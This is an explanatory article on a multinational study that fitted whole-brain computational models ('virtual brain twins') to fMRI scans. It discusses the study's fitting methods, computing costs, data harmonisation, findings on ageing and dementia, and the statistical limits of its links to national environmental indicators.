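Vázquez reports a close match between the twins' virtual MRI signals and the participants' scans, but gives neither the measure nor the score. Other studies suggest that scores for individuals may be modest. When cuBNM's developers fitted models to 96 young adults, their best version had an average correlation of 0.43 between each person's simulated and real functional connectivity. Models usually match group averages better, partly because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scans.

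### Searching for the parameters

The most obvious way to find the best parameters is a grid search, which simulates every combination of evenly spaced values for each parameter. According to *Optimizing Biophysical Large-Scale Brain Circuit Models With Deep Neural Networks*, this kind of exhaustive search is the most common approach, but the number of combinations grows so quickly with each added parameter that most studies tune only one.

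*Towards an efficient validation of dynamical whole-brain models* (Wischnewski, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how computing time grows with the number of parameters. In its example, a computer with 48 processors tests 48 values of one parameter in 100 seconds. Testing 48 values of each of three parameters means 110,592 combinations and takes 64 hours. For 100 people, the same search takes about nine months.

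One study compared grid search with four faster methods, using scans and individual connectomes from 105 healthy people. Its model was simpler than the DMF and represented each of 100 regions as a single oscillator. The parameters adjusted were the strength of coupling between regions, the delay in their signals and, in a second round, the amount of noise. The study recommended two of the faster methods, an evolutionary search and a Bayesian search.

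The evolutionary method, covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), draws a group of parameter combinations at random from a cloud centred on a first guess and simulates each one. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the better half of the group, adjusts the cloud's size and shape, and draws again. Over many rounds, the cloud shrinks around a good solution.

Bayesian optimisation starts with a handful of simulations. It uses their scores to estimate the score of every untested combination and how uncertain each estimate is. If coupling values of 1, 1.5 and 2 scored 0.25, 0.41 and 0.38, for example, the next simulation might use 1.7, which is close to the best results so far, or 3, where the score is still very uncertain. It suits slow models because it uses all the earlier results to choose each new simulation.

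With three parameters, Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES both matched the grid search in less than 6% of its computing time. With two parameters, whether they saved time depended on the method. For one person whose results Wischnewski and colleagues show in detail, the grid took 40 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), fifteen runs of Bayesian optimisation took 15, and fifteen runs of CMA-ES took 396. Researchers repeat these searches from different starting points because a single run can settle on a combination of parameters that fits better than similar ones but is not the best overall.

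The following examples show how much the cost varies. Because the models and computers differ, the times are not a direct contest between methods.

| Search | Work | Measure of fit | Simulations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two parameters | Wischnewski and colleagues | Correlation of functional connectivity | 3,072 per person | 40 core-hours |
| Grid, three parameters | Wischnewski and colleagues | Correlation of functional connectivity | 85,536 per person | 1,200 core-hours |
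| Grid, three parameters | cuBNM | Combined cost | 10,648 for a group average | 32 minutes on a graphics processor |
| CMA-ES, three parameters | cuBNM | Combined cost | 3,457 for a group average | 20 minutes on a graphics processor |
| Bayesian, two parameters | *Neural mass modeling for the masses* | FCD distance | About 150 for a group's pooled scans | Minutes on a personal computer |

Because the model includes random noise, the best score among several hundred may be partly due to luck. Herzog and colleagues therefore used the estimated average score for each combination in their Bayesian search, rather than the best single result. They then ran the model with the chosen parameters 96 more times, using different starting conditions. The model also reproduced important features of the group's average functional connectivity, although the search had used only FCD.

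### Learning the parameters from simulations

In simulation-based inference, researchers choose a plausible range of parameter values, then simulate scans using many combinations from that range. They summarise each simulated scan with features such as average connectivity and its variation over time. A neural network learns from these examples how the features relate to the parameters that produced them. Given the features of a real scan, it returns a probability for each possible set of parameters.

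Researchers choose the features, and the network learns during training how much each one reveals about each parameter, so there is no single distance to minimise. The result also shows uncertainty, which a search for the one best combination of parameter values does not. If a scan fits both strong coupling with strong inhibition and weak coupling with weak inhibition, a well-trained network should assign some probability to each.

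Researchers do most of the computation before they fit the model to the first person's scan. Once trained, the network can process another scan in a fraction of a second if the scan resembles the simulations and the model uses the same connectome. If each person has a different connectome, researchers must train a separate network for each person or train one network on a larger set of simulations that includes the differences.

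This approach is common in work on virtual brain twins. The review *Virtual brain twins* describes probabilistic machine learning as the typical way to estimate parameters, and *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* lists Bayesian inference as a construction stage after the simulations.

### Which method the team could have used

IFISC and the press reports don't name the search method or list the parameters that the team adjusted. The team ran about 430 simulations per person on average, which narrows the possibilities a little. That is enough for a grid of about 20 values for each of two parameters, but only seven or eight values for each of three. It is also more than enough for a Bayesian search like the one in FastDMF, so that method is plausible, particularly since Herzog had used it before.

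However, the average could be misleading. If every twin has the same connectome, a given set of parameter values produces the same simulation for everyone, apart from details such as scan length. The team could then have compared each scan with a shared library of three million simulations, or trained a neural network on that library.

### Computing thousands of models

Three million simulations over nearly two years average about one every 20 seconds. Fairly modest equipment could keep up that pace, although the reported two years may include interruptions and repeated analyses.

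cuBNM shows how much faster the work can be. It is free software that runs whole-brain models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to carry out thousands of calculations at once. Steps within a simulation have to run in order, because each depends on the one before. But separate simulations can run at the same time, and so can the calculations for different regions within one step. cuBNM gives each region its own processing thread and completes a step for all regions before starting the next.

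Its developers simulated 15 minutes of activity in 100 regions with a DMF model, which took nine million steps of a tenth of a millisecond each. One simulation took 161 seconds on a single core of an ordinary processor. A GPU running about 2,000 simulations together averaged 0.18 seconds per simulation.

They used this speed to fit models to several hundred young adults, basing each model on that person's own connectome. This took about 28 million simulations and 1,426 hours of GPU time, and would have taken about 141 years on a single CPU core. They estimated that renting the GPUs would cost €1,556, compared with €48,504 for multicore CPUs.

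At the same speed, three million simulations would take about six days on one GPU, though the HDMF would probably run somewhat more slowly because it has an extra equation for each region. The developers ran each search twice and used about 27,000 simulations per fitted model, far more than the average for the twins. Doing the same for 6,986 people would require roughly 190 million simulations, which would take about 400 days on one GPU or less than two weeks on 32.

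Faster computing also allows more detailed models. In cuBNM's simplest example, every region had the same local settings, and the search adjusted three parameters. Another version gave each of seven brain networks its own settings, which raised the total to 15 parameters. A grid search testing just five values of each would require more than 30 billion simulations, but CMA-ES could search them without trying every combination. The average correlation between a person's simulated and measured functional connectivity rose from 0.23 to 0.43.

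Some of this improvement may come from the more flexible model fitting chance variation in a single scan. A better match therefore doesn't guarantee that the parameters are more accurate, or that only one set of values would fit.

The developers also gave all the simulations the same random noise, because the twins are meant for comparing people. With different noise, two people with identical scans could receive different parameters.

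### A personal connectome or a shared one

Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues explain in their article on personalised medicine that a model's connectome can come from the person being modelled or from a wider population. Wischnewski and colleagues used individual connectomes, while FastDMF used connectomes from groups of healthy people and fitted them to pooled scans.

An individual connectome can include real differences in a person's wiring, such as damaged fibres. But it requires a diffusion MRI scan, which many fMRI studies did not collect. Fibre tracing can also miss fibres that cross or bend sharply, and it can show direct connections between regions that have none. Averaging connectomes from many people reduces random errors, but it also removes individual differences and cannot correct errors that occur in everyone.

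The choice is especially important for dementia. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues report that earlier models explained brain activity in Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal degeneration by a combination of weakened fibre tracts and neurons that were too hard to excite. If a patient has lost fibres but the neurons respond normally, a model with the patient's own connectome could represent the loss directly. A model with a healthy average connectome could reproduce the effect of weaker connectivity only by changing something else, such as global coupling or excitability, so the fibre loss might look like a change in the neurons.

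Researchers can reduce this problem by using a separate average connectome for each diagnosis, or by weakening connections in regions where the person's brain has shrunk. Both methods add assumptions, and an average for each diagnosis would still miss differences between early and late stages of the same disease.

In Vázquez's article, Ibáñez mentions a functional MRI scan but no diffusion scan when describing the twins. This suggests that many or all of them use a shared connectome. Few large international collections have good diffusion scans for every participant, which makes this more likely but not certain. If so, those twins lack the individual structural data that EBRAINS includes in a virtual brain twin.

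### Pooling scans from 16 countries

Scans from different hospitals can differ even when the people are similar. Scanners vary in magnetic strength, picture resolution and the time between pictures. Some hospitals also ask people to keep their eyes open, while others ask them to close their eyes. Closing the eyes changes activity in the visual regions and makes people more likely to fall asleep. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues warn that brain data are often noisy, short and collected with different protocols, particularly in places with less access to advanced equipment. Technical differences can therefore coincide with the differences in living conditions that researchers want to study.

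Head movement is a particular problem for functional connectivity. When the head moves, the signal changes in many places at once, which often makes nearby regions look more strongly connected and distant regions less so. Older people and patients tend to move more, so poor correction could produce false effects of age or disease. Researchers can delete the affected images or exclude people who moved a lot. But strict exclusion removes many of the most severely ill patients, so the remaining group may no longer represent people with the disease.

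Short scans give less certain correlations. As a rough illustration, assume that a slow BOLD signal provides one independent observation every ten seconds. With *n* independent observations, the standard error of a correlation, after a common mathematical transformation, is

SE = 1/√(n − 3)

If the true correlation is 0.3, a five-minute scan will usually give a value between about −0.07 and 0.60, and a ten-minute scan between about 0.05 and 0.51. A model fitted to the shorter scan has to match more random variation. Simulations should therefore have the same length and time between images as the person's scan. Comparing a short scan with an hour of simulated activity would treat ordinary uncertainty in the scan as a failure of the model.

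The average is 437 people per country, but the press reports do not give the figure for each one. Pooled studies often have a few very large groups and many small ones, and the large groups then have the most influence on the overall results. A worse problem arises if one country supplies mostly patients and another mostly healthy people. If each country also uses its own scanner, it becomes impossible to separate the effects of disease, country and scanner.

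Statisticians can correct for differences between scanning sites if the groups overlap enough. A common method is ComBat, which geneticists developed to combine data from different laboratory batches. In simplified form, its correction is

y′ = e + (y − e − s)/d

where *y* is the person's measurement and *e* is the value expected for someone of that age, sex and diagnosis. The site's average error is *s*, and *d* compares the spread of values at that site with the spread overall.

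For example, suppose the expected connectivity is 0.35, and one hospital's values are 0.05 too low on average and spread only two-thirds as widely as usual. A person there with a measured connectivity of 0.35 is above that hospital's normal level, so the corrected value is 0.35 + 0.05/(2/3) = 0.425. Estimates of *s* and *d* are unreliable for a small site, so ComBat pulls the estimates for each connection towards the average for all connections at that site.

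Researchers can apply such a correction before or after fitting. Before fitting, correcting each of the 4,005 correlations separately can produce a set of values that no real signals could have. It also leaves the original signals unchanged, so it does not help with FCD. Correcting the fitted parameters avoids these problems, but a scanner difference may already have pushed the search towards a quite different solution. Neither approach can recover information that a poor scan did not record. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues cite procedures used in brain-clock studies to reduce differences in device, protocol and signal quality, but they do not describe how the twin study combined its scans.

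Vázquez reports that the main results remained consistent when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, country, MRI scanner and data quality. Such an analysis typically uses a regression to estimate the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. The researchers must have varied the adjustments by question, because they could not hold diagnosis constant when comparing diagnoses.

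The list covers the most obvious alternative explanations, including scanner differences. Its value depends on how the team measured data quality and how much the groups overlapped. For example, if quality was a single score for the whole scan, the adjustment might miss brief movements that affected only some connections. "Consistent" could mean that the effects kept the same direction, stayed about the same size, or passed a statistical threshold each time.

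### What other researchers can reuse

The team shared its data, code and simulations partly so that other specialists could reproduce the results, but Vazquez does not say whether "data" includes the participants' original scans. Hospitals often restrict access to brain scans because they are medical information and can sometimes be used to identify people.

The simulations are useful even without the scans. If they include the simulated BOLD signals and the parameters behind them, other researchers can examine how each parameter affects activity without rerunning the simulations. With 90 regions and 300 time points per simulation, the signals from three million simulations take up around 320 gigabytes, which is practical to store. The underlying neural activity would need about a thousand times as much space, so the team may have kept only a summary of it.

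Someone with measures from the real scans could also refit each person's model, using a different criterion for how well it matches those measures, and see whether the parameters change. Using another atlas or cleaning the data differently would require the original scans.

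## Age, sex and diagnosis in the fitted models

The team compared the fitted models by their level of neural activity, its variability over time, and the balance between excitation and inhibition. The press reports do not give the team's formulas, but standard measures illustrate what each quantity means.

### Activity, variability and balance

The level of activity in a DMF is usually the average firing rate of the excitatory neurons, in one region or across the brain. Variability covers both the size of the swings around that average and how predictable they are. Two invented regions show why the average is not enough:

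| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (Hz) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Region B (Hz) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both regions average 3 Hz, and both have a standard deviation of 1 Hz. In region A, a rate of 2 Hz always leads to 4 Hz in the next second. In region B, 2 Hz leads to another 2 Hz half the time and to 4 Hz the other half. Entropy puts a number on this uncertainty:

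H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each possible next value. After a rate of 2 Hz, the entropy is 0 bits in region A, where only one value can follow, and 1 bit in region B, where the next value is a coin toss. Researchers who work with continuous signals often use sample entropy, which checks how often two similar stretches of a signal continue in a similar way.

Regions that fire at the same rate can also differ in their balance between excitation and inhibition. With the DMF's constants, a net current of 0.377 nA produces a firing rate of about 3 Hz. A region reaches that current with 0.417 nA of excitation and 0.040 nA of inhibition, or with 0.457 nA of excitation and 0.080 nA of inhibition. Excitation is about ten times as strong as inhibition in the first case and less than six times as strong in the second.

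All these measurements come from the same simulation, so one change in the model can move several of them. If each rise in firing causes a further rise half as large, a disturbance takes about twice as long to fade as it would without this feedback. If the further rise is four-fifths as large, the disturbance takes about five times as long to fade. Going from the first case to the second also makes activity easier to predict from one moment to the next and increases its swings by about 60%. IFISC reports that the speed at which inhibition adapts also affects regularity in the HDMF.

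### Age

Vázquez reports that age was most closely linked to how regular or unpredictable the simulated activity was, but does not give a correlation or say whether activity was more or less regular in older people's twins. Even the closest link could be weak. With 6,986 people, a correlation of 0.024 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance but account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation.

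Other studies give an idea of what would count as a strong correlation with age. *Frequency‐Resolved Cortical Functional Connectivity Across the Adult Lifespan* examined connectivity separately for rhythms between 1 and 100 cycles per second. Its largest correlation with age was −0.32, at 12 cycles per second, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Brain clocks correlate with age much more strongly because they combine many connections and researchers train them to predict age. The clock in *Creative experiences and brain clocks* reached a correlation of 0.742 in 1,240 people, but its predictions were still wrong by 8.7 years on average.

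The link with age comes from comparing people of different ages at one time, so it may not show how activity changes as one person grows older. A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old also differ in schooling, childhood illness and medication, and the 80-year-old is among those of their generation who have survived and are well enough to be scanned. Slower blood vessel responses in older people could also smooth the BOLD signal, and a fitted model might reproduce that smoothing as more regular neural activity.

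Two earlier projects from overlapping groups of researchers used fitted models to look for the mechanisms of brain ageing, and reached opposite conclusions about excitability. In *Diversity-sensitive brain clocks linked to biophysical mechanisms in aging and dementia*, Coronel-Oliveros, Moguilner and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Their 1,399 participants were healthy people from richer and poorer parts of the world and patients with Alzheimer's disease or behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, the form that first changes behaviour. They trained a brain clock to estimate age, then used a whole-brain model to look for the cause of the gap between estimated and real age. In healthy people, larger gaps were associated with hyperexcitability and weakened structural connections.

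The second project used MRI scans of 1,084 healthy adults. *From Biophysical Mechanisms of Brain Clocks to Biobehavioral Age Gaps* (Ibáñez, 2025) reports that people with faster brain ageing had weaker coupling between regions and more inhibition. Both projects found weaker connections between regions, but the first found too much excitation, while the second found extra inhibition.

Both results concern brain-age gaps, while the finding reported from the twins concerns age itself, so neither is a direct check on the twins. A feature could change steadily with age in everyone without distinguishing people whose brains look old for their age.

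Healthy ageing and disease may also affect different features. *Divergence of cortical neurophysiology across different neurodegenerative disorders compared to healthy ageing* found no significant effect of healthy ageing on overall connectivity, but widespread changes in Alzheimer's disease. Patients had stronger connectivity in slow rhythms and weaker connectivity in the faster alpha and beta bands. This fits the general pattern in the twins, where age was most closely linked to regularity and the diagnoses involved several features. In January 2025, Ranasinghe, Verma and colleagues wrote in *Distinct associations of excitatory‐inhibitory (E/I) imbalance in aging and in Alzheimer’s disease* that it was unknown whether ageing disturbs the excitation-inhibition balance by the same mechanisms as Alzheimer's disease.

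### Diagnosis

The three patient groups differed from healthy people in activity level, variability of activity and excitation-inhibition balance, taken together. Patients with frontotemporal degeneration differed most overall, although their activity was not uniformly higher or lower. Vázquez gives no effect size for any group and does not describe how the team measured the overall difference.

Several small differences can add up to a large one. If the features vary independently in healthy people, the distance between a patient group and the healthy average is

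D = √(Σ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the group's average difference in feature *i*, measured in standard deviations of the healthy group. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one feature, because the two groups overlap almost completely. But if 90 independent features each differ by that much, the distance is 1.9, and a method that uses all of them could separate most patients from most healthy people.

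Real features are related, and this matters as much as their number. For two features with a correlation of ρ in healthy people, the distance becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a disease raises both features by half a standard deviation. The distance is only 0.53, because many healthy people are also high on both. If the disease raises one feature and lowers the other by the same amount, the distance is 1.58. Similarly, someone a little taller and a little lighter than average has a more unusual build than someone a little taller and a little heavier.

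Frontotemporal degeneration could show the largest departure from normal without a general rise or fall in activity. If firing increased in half the regions and decreased by the same amount in the other half, the whole-brain average would stay the same while every region moved away from normal. The reports do not identify which regions of the patients' twins were more active.

Ranking the diseases by distance requires care because chance errors inflate the distance, especially in small groups. The differences are squared, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. If a disease had no effect on 90 independent features, comparing 500 patients with 5,000 healthy people would still produce a distance of about 0.4 by chance. With 100 patients, the distance would be nearly 1. Frontotemporal degeneration is much rarer than Alzheimer's disease, so its group was probably smaller. The researchers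 could have corrected for this by repeatedly comparing groups of equal size, but the press reports give neither the group sizes nor the correction, if there was one.

Image quality may matter too. The frontal and temporal lobes lie close to air-filled spaces in the skull, which distort the magnetic field and weaken the fMRI signal in the areas this disease damages. The team's adjustment for data quality may have only partly corrected for this.

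The healthy pattern also has to suit a patient's age, since age affects the simulated activity. *Characterizing the heterogeneity of neurodegenerative diseases through EEG normative modeling* charted how EEG rhythms and connectivity change with age in healthy people over 40, then measured how far each patient departed from the expected values. Patients with Alzheimer's disease differed widely from one another, as did patients with Parkinson's disease, and some individual departures were associated with clinical assessments. An average for everyone with frontotemporal degeneration could likewise hide differences between patients, especially if the group includes both the behavioural and language forms.

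### Excitability in Alzheimer's disease

Experiments in mice give good reason to expect the balance between excitation and inhibition to change in Alzheimer's disease. *Distinct manifestations of excitatory-inhibitory imbalance associated with amyloid-β and tau* (Ranasinghe, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in mice that produce too much amyloid. Their excitatory neurons fire more, partly because the tissue clears glutamate too slowly, and their inhibitory neurons work poorly because they lack a component of their sodium channels. These mice consistently show overactive neurons and seizures. Results in mice with abnormal tau are less consistent, with overactive neurons in some experiments and underactive neurons in others.

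Between 20% and 60% of patients with Alzheimer's disease have seizures or other epileptic activity, depending on how sensitive the test is. This activity often appears before their thinking declines, and patients who have abnormal discharges between seizures get worse faster. This doesn't show that every patient's brain is too excitable, since those without epileptic activity might have a different problem or none of this kind.

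Ranasinghe and Kudo's team tested this in 82 patients with early Alzheimer's disease and 40 healthy people of similar age. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the weak magnetic fields that neural currents produce. MEG measures neural activity directly, millisecond by millisecond, so the response of blood vessels does not blur the result.

From these recordings, the researchers calculated two quantities in 210 cortical regions: neural excitability and neural fragility. To estimate excitability, they measured how steeply the signal's power falls between 15 and 50 cycles per second. Fast activity is normally weaker than slow activity, so a flatter slope means relatively more fast activity, which they interpret as more excitation or less inhibition. Neural fragility describes how a region handles input from the rest of the brain. A region is fragile if a small change in its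 connections would make the network unstable. To measure this, they fitted a simple network model to each recording and calculated the smallest change that would do so.

Excitability and fragility were both higher in the patients. A simple conversion of the reported test statistics gives differences of roughly 0.65 standard deviations for excitability and 0.8 for fragility. A randomly chosen patient would have higher excitability than a randomly chosen healthy person about two times in three, so the groups clearly differ, but excitability alone would be a poor test for the disease.

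Excitability rose mostly towards the back and lower side of the temporal and parietal lobes, while fragility rose mainly in regions along the middle of the brain and in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. Both were higher in patients with the lowest scores on a short test of thinking and memory than in patients with the best scores.

Some patients also had scans for amyloid, tau or the brain's use of sugar. Among 52 patients, regions with more amyloid had higher excitability and fragility. Among 35 patients, tau was strongly linked to excitability, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for amyloid. Tau had no significant link with fragility. Patients with epileptic activity stood out by their fragility. A single measure of excitation-inhibition balance may therefore combine at least two problems, one inside a region and one in how that region responds to other regions.

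The work supports the twins' general finding that Alzheimer's disease alters the balance. It can't confirm the direction of the change in the twins, because the press reports do not give it. The patients were also a narrower group than the people from 16 countries represented by the twins. Of the patients, 96% were white, and they averaged more than 16 years of education.

### Models of dementia that disagree

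Results from whole-brain models do not all match what the mouse and MEG studies suggest. In their 2025 EEG study, Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues found that neurons in the models of dementia patients were too hard to excite (hypoexcitability) and that structural connections were severely weakened. The same study found the opposite change in excitability in healthy people with older-looking brains.

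In *Biophysical models applied to dementia patients*, Moguilner, Herzog, Ibáñez and colleagues (2024) fitted a DMF to fMRI scans of 139 people with Alzheimer's disease, 118 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and 157 healthy people, and found a loss of inhibition. The study modelled 90 brain regions from resting-state fMRI using Herzog's FastDMF program, and is probably the closest forerunner of the twin study.

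Their model set the inhibition in each region by

Jᵢ = Bᵢ(1 + σαᵢ)

Bᵢ is the inhibition that keeps the region's firing rate at 3 to 4 Hz in the standard model. αᵢ is a score for how much tissue the patient group has lost there, and the search adjusted only σ. If σ is −0.1, for example, a region with a tissue-loss score of 2 has 20% less inhibition than normal. The best σ was close to zero in healthy people, negative in Alzheimer's disease and more negative still in frontotemporal dementia. That order matches the twins, where frontotemporal degeneration also departed furthest from normal.

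To test whether the location of the damage mattered, Moguilner and colleagues shuffled the tissue-loss scores among the regions. The average mismatch between real and simulated connectivity, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from about 0.6 to 0.79, so the real pattern of damage helped the model. But the search could adjust only inhibition, and the connectome and global coupling were the same for everyone, so lost fibres or weaker excitation would also have appeared as a difference in inhibition. Moguilner and colleagues note that the model did not directly assess the balance between excitation and inhibition.

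| Work | Method | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues, 2025 | Model fitted to EEG | 1,399 | More excitable in healthy people with older-looking brains, less excitable in dementia |
| Ibáñez | Model fitted to MRI | 1,084 | More inhibition in healthy people with faster brain ageing |
| Moguilner and colleagues | DMF fitted to fMRI | 414 | Less inhibition in both dementias |
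| Ranasinghe and colleagues | MEG signal analysis | 122 | More excitable in early Alzheimer's disease |

Disease stage could explain part of the disagreement. In their 2026 paper on a model of brain rhythms, Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues suggest that the model could simulate a shift from early hyperexcitability to later hypoexcitability as a person goes from no symptoms to dementia. Patients whose epileptic activity begins before their memory fails would fit this account.

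Other results fit it poorly. Moguilner and colleagues found that inhibition fell further with more years of disease, with correlations of −0.66 for Alzheimer's patients in high-income countries and −0.63 for those in Latin America. They grouped patients by years of disease before fitting, so the correlations would probably be weaker across individuals, but the direction is the opposite of the one predicted. They also cite MEG work by van Nifterick and colleagues, which found signs of hyperexcitability in patients with dementia but none at an early stage. Ranasinghe and colleagues found the highest excitability in the patients who did worst on the test of thinking and memory.

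"Excitation" may also refer to different things in different methods. When researchers infer excitability from the slope of an MEG signal, they generally assume that excitatory synapses act faster than inhibitory ones. In the DMF, excitatory synapses are slower than inhibitory ones because the model's only excitatory receptors are slow NMDA receptors. More excitation would therefore change the timing of activity differently in the two cases.

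Because inhibition in the twins adjusts itself, a region that loses incoming fibres would lower its own inhibition until its firing recovered. A researcher who looked only at inhibitory strength would see a loss of inhibition, while one who looked at incoming excitation would see too little input to the same region. This could reconcile some of the EEG and fMRI findings, and the team could look for it by reporting the excitatory and inhibitory currents separately.

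### Mild cognitive impairment

The best comparison for mild cognitive impairment, the earliest of the three diagnoses, is a small study of 30 people by Monteverdi, Conca and colleagues, *Virtual brain and electroencephalography explain the variance of memory alterations*. Tests for amyloid and tau indicated early Alzheimer's disease in 18 of the participants but not in the other 12. The researchers built a virtual brain for each person from MRI data and also recorded EEG with many electrodes.

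The virtual brains showed no difference in excitation-inhibition balance between the groups of 18 and 12 people. This is weak evidence that there is no difference, because a study with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Both differences in the MEG study of Alzheimer's patients were smaller than that. But in the EEG, people with the Alzheimer's markers had less fast activity relative to slow activity, mainly because their alpha rhythm was weaker.

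In both groups, the model's synaptic parameters for the limbic network, which is involved in memory and emotion, correlated with verbal episodic memory, the ability to remember things such as a list of words or a story. The parameters may therefore be more closely related to how well a person's memory works than to whether Alzheimer's disease is the cause. Monteverdi and colleagues also report that virtual-brain and EEG measurements together explained more than 90% of the variation in memory scores. Such a figure can be misleading with so few people, because fifteen measurements unrelated to memory would explain about half the variation among 30 people by chance. The formula combining the measurements would need to predict memory in new patients before anyone could rely on it.

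The twin study and the one by Monteverdi and colleagues differ in size and in the groups they compared. The twin study found differences between people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people, while Monteverdi and colleagues compared two groups who both had the condition. Both results can be right if people with poor memory have altered synaptic parameters whatever the cause, since they would then differ from healthy people but not necessarily from one another.

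### Sex

Vázquez lists sex, age and environmental factors among the influences that the twins revealed, but does not say which features differed between women and men, in what direction or by how much. Women's simulated activity could be more regular than men's at every age, change faster later in life, or be affected more by a disease. A difference that is the same at every age could come from the blood, because women have fewer red blood cells on average and this slightly changes the BOLD signal.

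Earlier studies found sex differences mainly in ageing and disease. In the 2025 EEG study, Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues reported larger brain-age gaps in women than in men, and especially large ones in women with Alzheimer's disease. *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia* (2024), which used both fMRI and EEG, also found larger gaps in women in its Latin American groups, among both healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease. A brain-age gap does not identify a mechanism, so neither finding indicates which twin parameter should differ between women and men.

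Moguilner and colleagues found that, among Latin American patients with Alzheimer's disease, the correlation between years of disease and the inhibition parameter was −0.69 in women and −0.58 in men. They describe this as faster progression in women. However, a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so the stronger correlation does not by itself show faster progression. The sex difference was statistically significant, but the group had only 39 patients. They found no such difference in frontotemporal dementia, or among Alzheimer's patients in high-income countries.

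## Living conditions and the fitted models

The team also compared the fitted models with the participants' living conditions. 张 reports that the team examined ten domains of the exposome and found associations with features of the twins in seven. The strongest associations involved democratic conditions, soil and water quality, and air pollution. In the Chinese article, democratic conditions appear as "free choice", which may be a translation of an indicator about free elections. The press reports do not name all ten domains or connect any domain with a particular feature of the models, so it is unclear whether dirtier air is associated with stronger inhibition, weaker inhibition or less regular activity.

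In a separate analysis, the team used data about individual participants and found associations with access to healthcare, childhood experiences and financial situation.

The university release and 张 both use the word "association", which means only that two quantities vary together. Some newspapers went further. Vázquez calls pollution one of the "influential factors" in brain activity. According to a subheading in Cooperativa.cl's *Estudio chileno creó 7.000 cerebros digitales "gemelos" para investigar la mente humana* (2026), the team confirmed the impact of pollution, healthcare access, childhood and finances. "Impact" implies that the same people would have different brain activity today if they had lived in other conditions. That is a much stronger claim, and comparing people in different places rarely shows whether it is true.

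### National figures and individual lives

The democracy indicator has to describe a whole country. Soil, water and air vary from one town to the next, but earlier projects from overlapping groups of researchers used national figures for these too. *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia*, for example, used each country's average concentration of fine particles in the air. The twin study probably did something similar, since the reports describe its individual data separately, as a supplementary analysis. If so, the study used the same pollution figure for everyone scanned in a country, whether they lived beside a motorway or on a farm.

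Drawing conclusions about individuals from such figures can lead to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the people in them. The invented numbers below show how this happens. In each country, half the participants breathe cleaner air and half breathe dirtier air. Pollution is in micrograms per cubic metre, and the score could be any feature of a twin.

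| Country | Pollution, cleaner half | Score, cleaner half | Pollution, dirtier half | Score, dirtier half | National average pollution | National average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 42 | 15 | 38 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 52 | 25 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 25 | 62 | 35 | 58 | 30 | 60 |

Pollution that is 10 units higher is associated with a score 10 points higher when comparing countries, but 4 points lower within each country. A researcher with only the national pollution figures would therefore get the direction of the within-country association wrong. Something else must differ between the three countries, such as their scanners, incomes or how hospitals recruited participants.

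The twin study is less vulnerable than a study that compares only national averages, because its brain scans, ages and diagnoses come from individuals. The researchers can therefore correct for age if one country supplied older participants. National figures are a reasonable measure of democracy, since everyone in a country lives under the same government, even if it treats them differently. They are a poor measure of the air a particular person breathes.

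Another difficulty is that the exposome covers a lifetime, but a national indicator usually covers one year. If the team used the year of the scan, as in the 34-country study of brain clocks, a 70-year-old scanned in Chile in 2020 would receive the country's democracy figure for 2020. That person lived under military rule from about the age of 23 to 40. A recent immigrant would receive a figure for a country where they had spent little of their life.

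### How much 16 countries can show

If an indicator has one value per country, 16 countries supply 16 values. Scanning more people makes the average brain measurement for each country more precise, but it doesn't supply a seventeenth value. To test a simple correlation *r* across *n* countries, researchers calculate

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 16 countries, *t* has to be above 2.145 or below −2.145 to reach the usual 5% threshold. The correlation must therefore be stronger than about 0.5 in either direction, however many people the team scanned. The requirement falls as the number of independent values grows:

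| Independent values | Weakest correlation that reaches the 5% threshold | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 34 | 0.34 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 6,986 | 0.02 | 0.05% |

A correlation of 0.5 between countries is large, but one unusual country can produce it. If 15 countries show no relationship and the sixteenth lies four standard deviations above their average on both the indicator and the brain measure, the correlation across all 16 is exactly 0.5. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis 16 times, leaving out a different country each time.

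The correlation has to be even stronger when several domains are tested. With ten tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, which requires a correlation above 0.66. A study with so few countries is also likely to miss real associations. If the true correlation for some domain were 0.5, a study of 16 countries would detect it only about half the time, even without the correction. The three domains in which the team found no association may therefore matter too.

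It would be a serious mistake to analyse a national indicator as if it gave 6,986 independent values. People in the same country share a language, a health system and often a scanner, so their results tend to resemble one another. Suppose that just 5% of the variation in some brain feature lies between countries, for reasons unrelated to the indicator. With *m* people in each country and a share ρ of the variation between countries, the true standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

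√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 437 people per country and ρ = 0.05, this is 4.8. An indicator with no connection to the brain would then pass the 5% threshold about 68% of the time, so about seven in ten irrelevant domains would appear to have an association. Even with ρ at 0.01, four in ten would. The team may have avoided this mistake, since its adjustment for country suggests that it was aware of the problem. But seven associations out of ten are persuasive only if the analysis treated the countries correctly.

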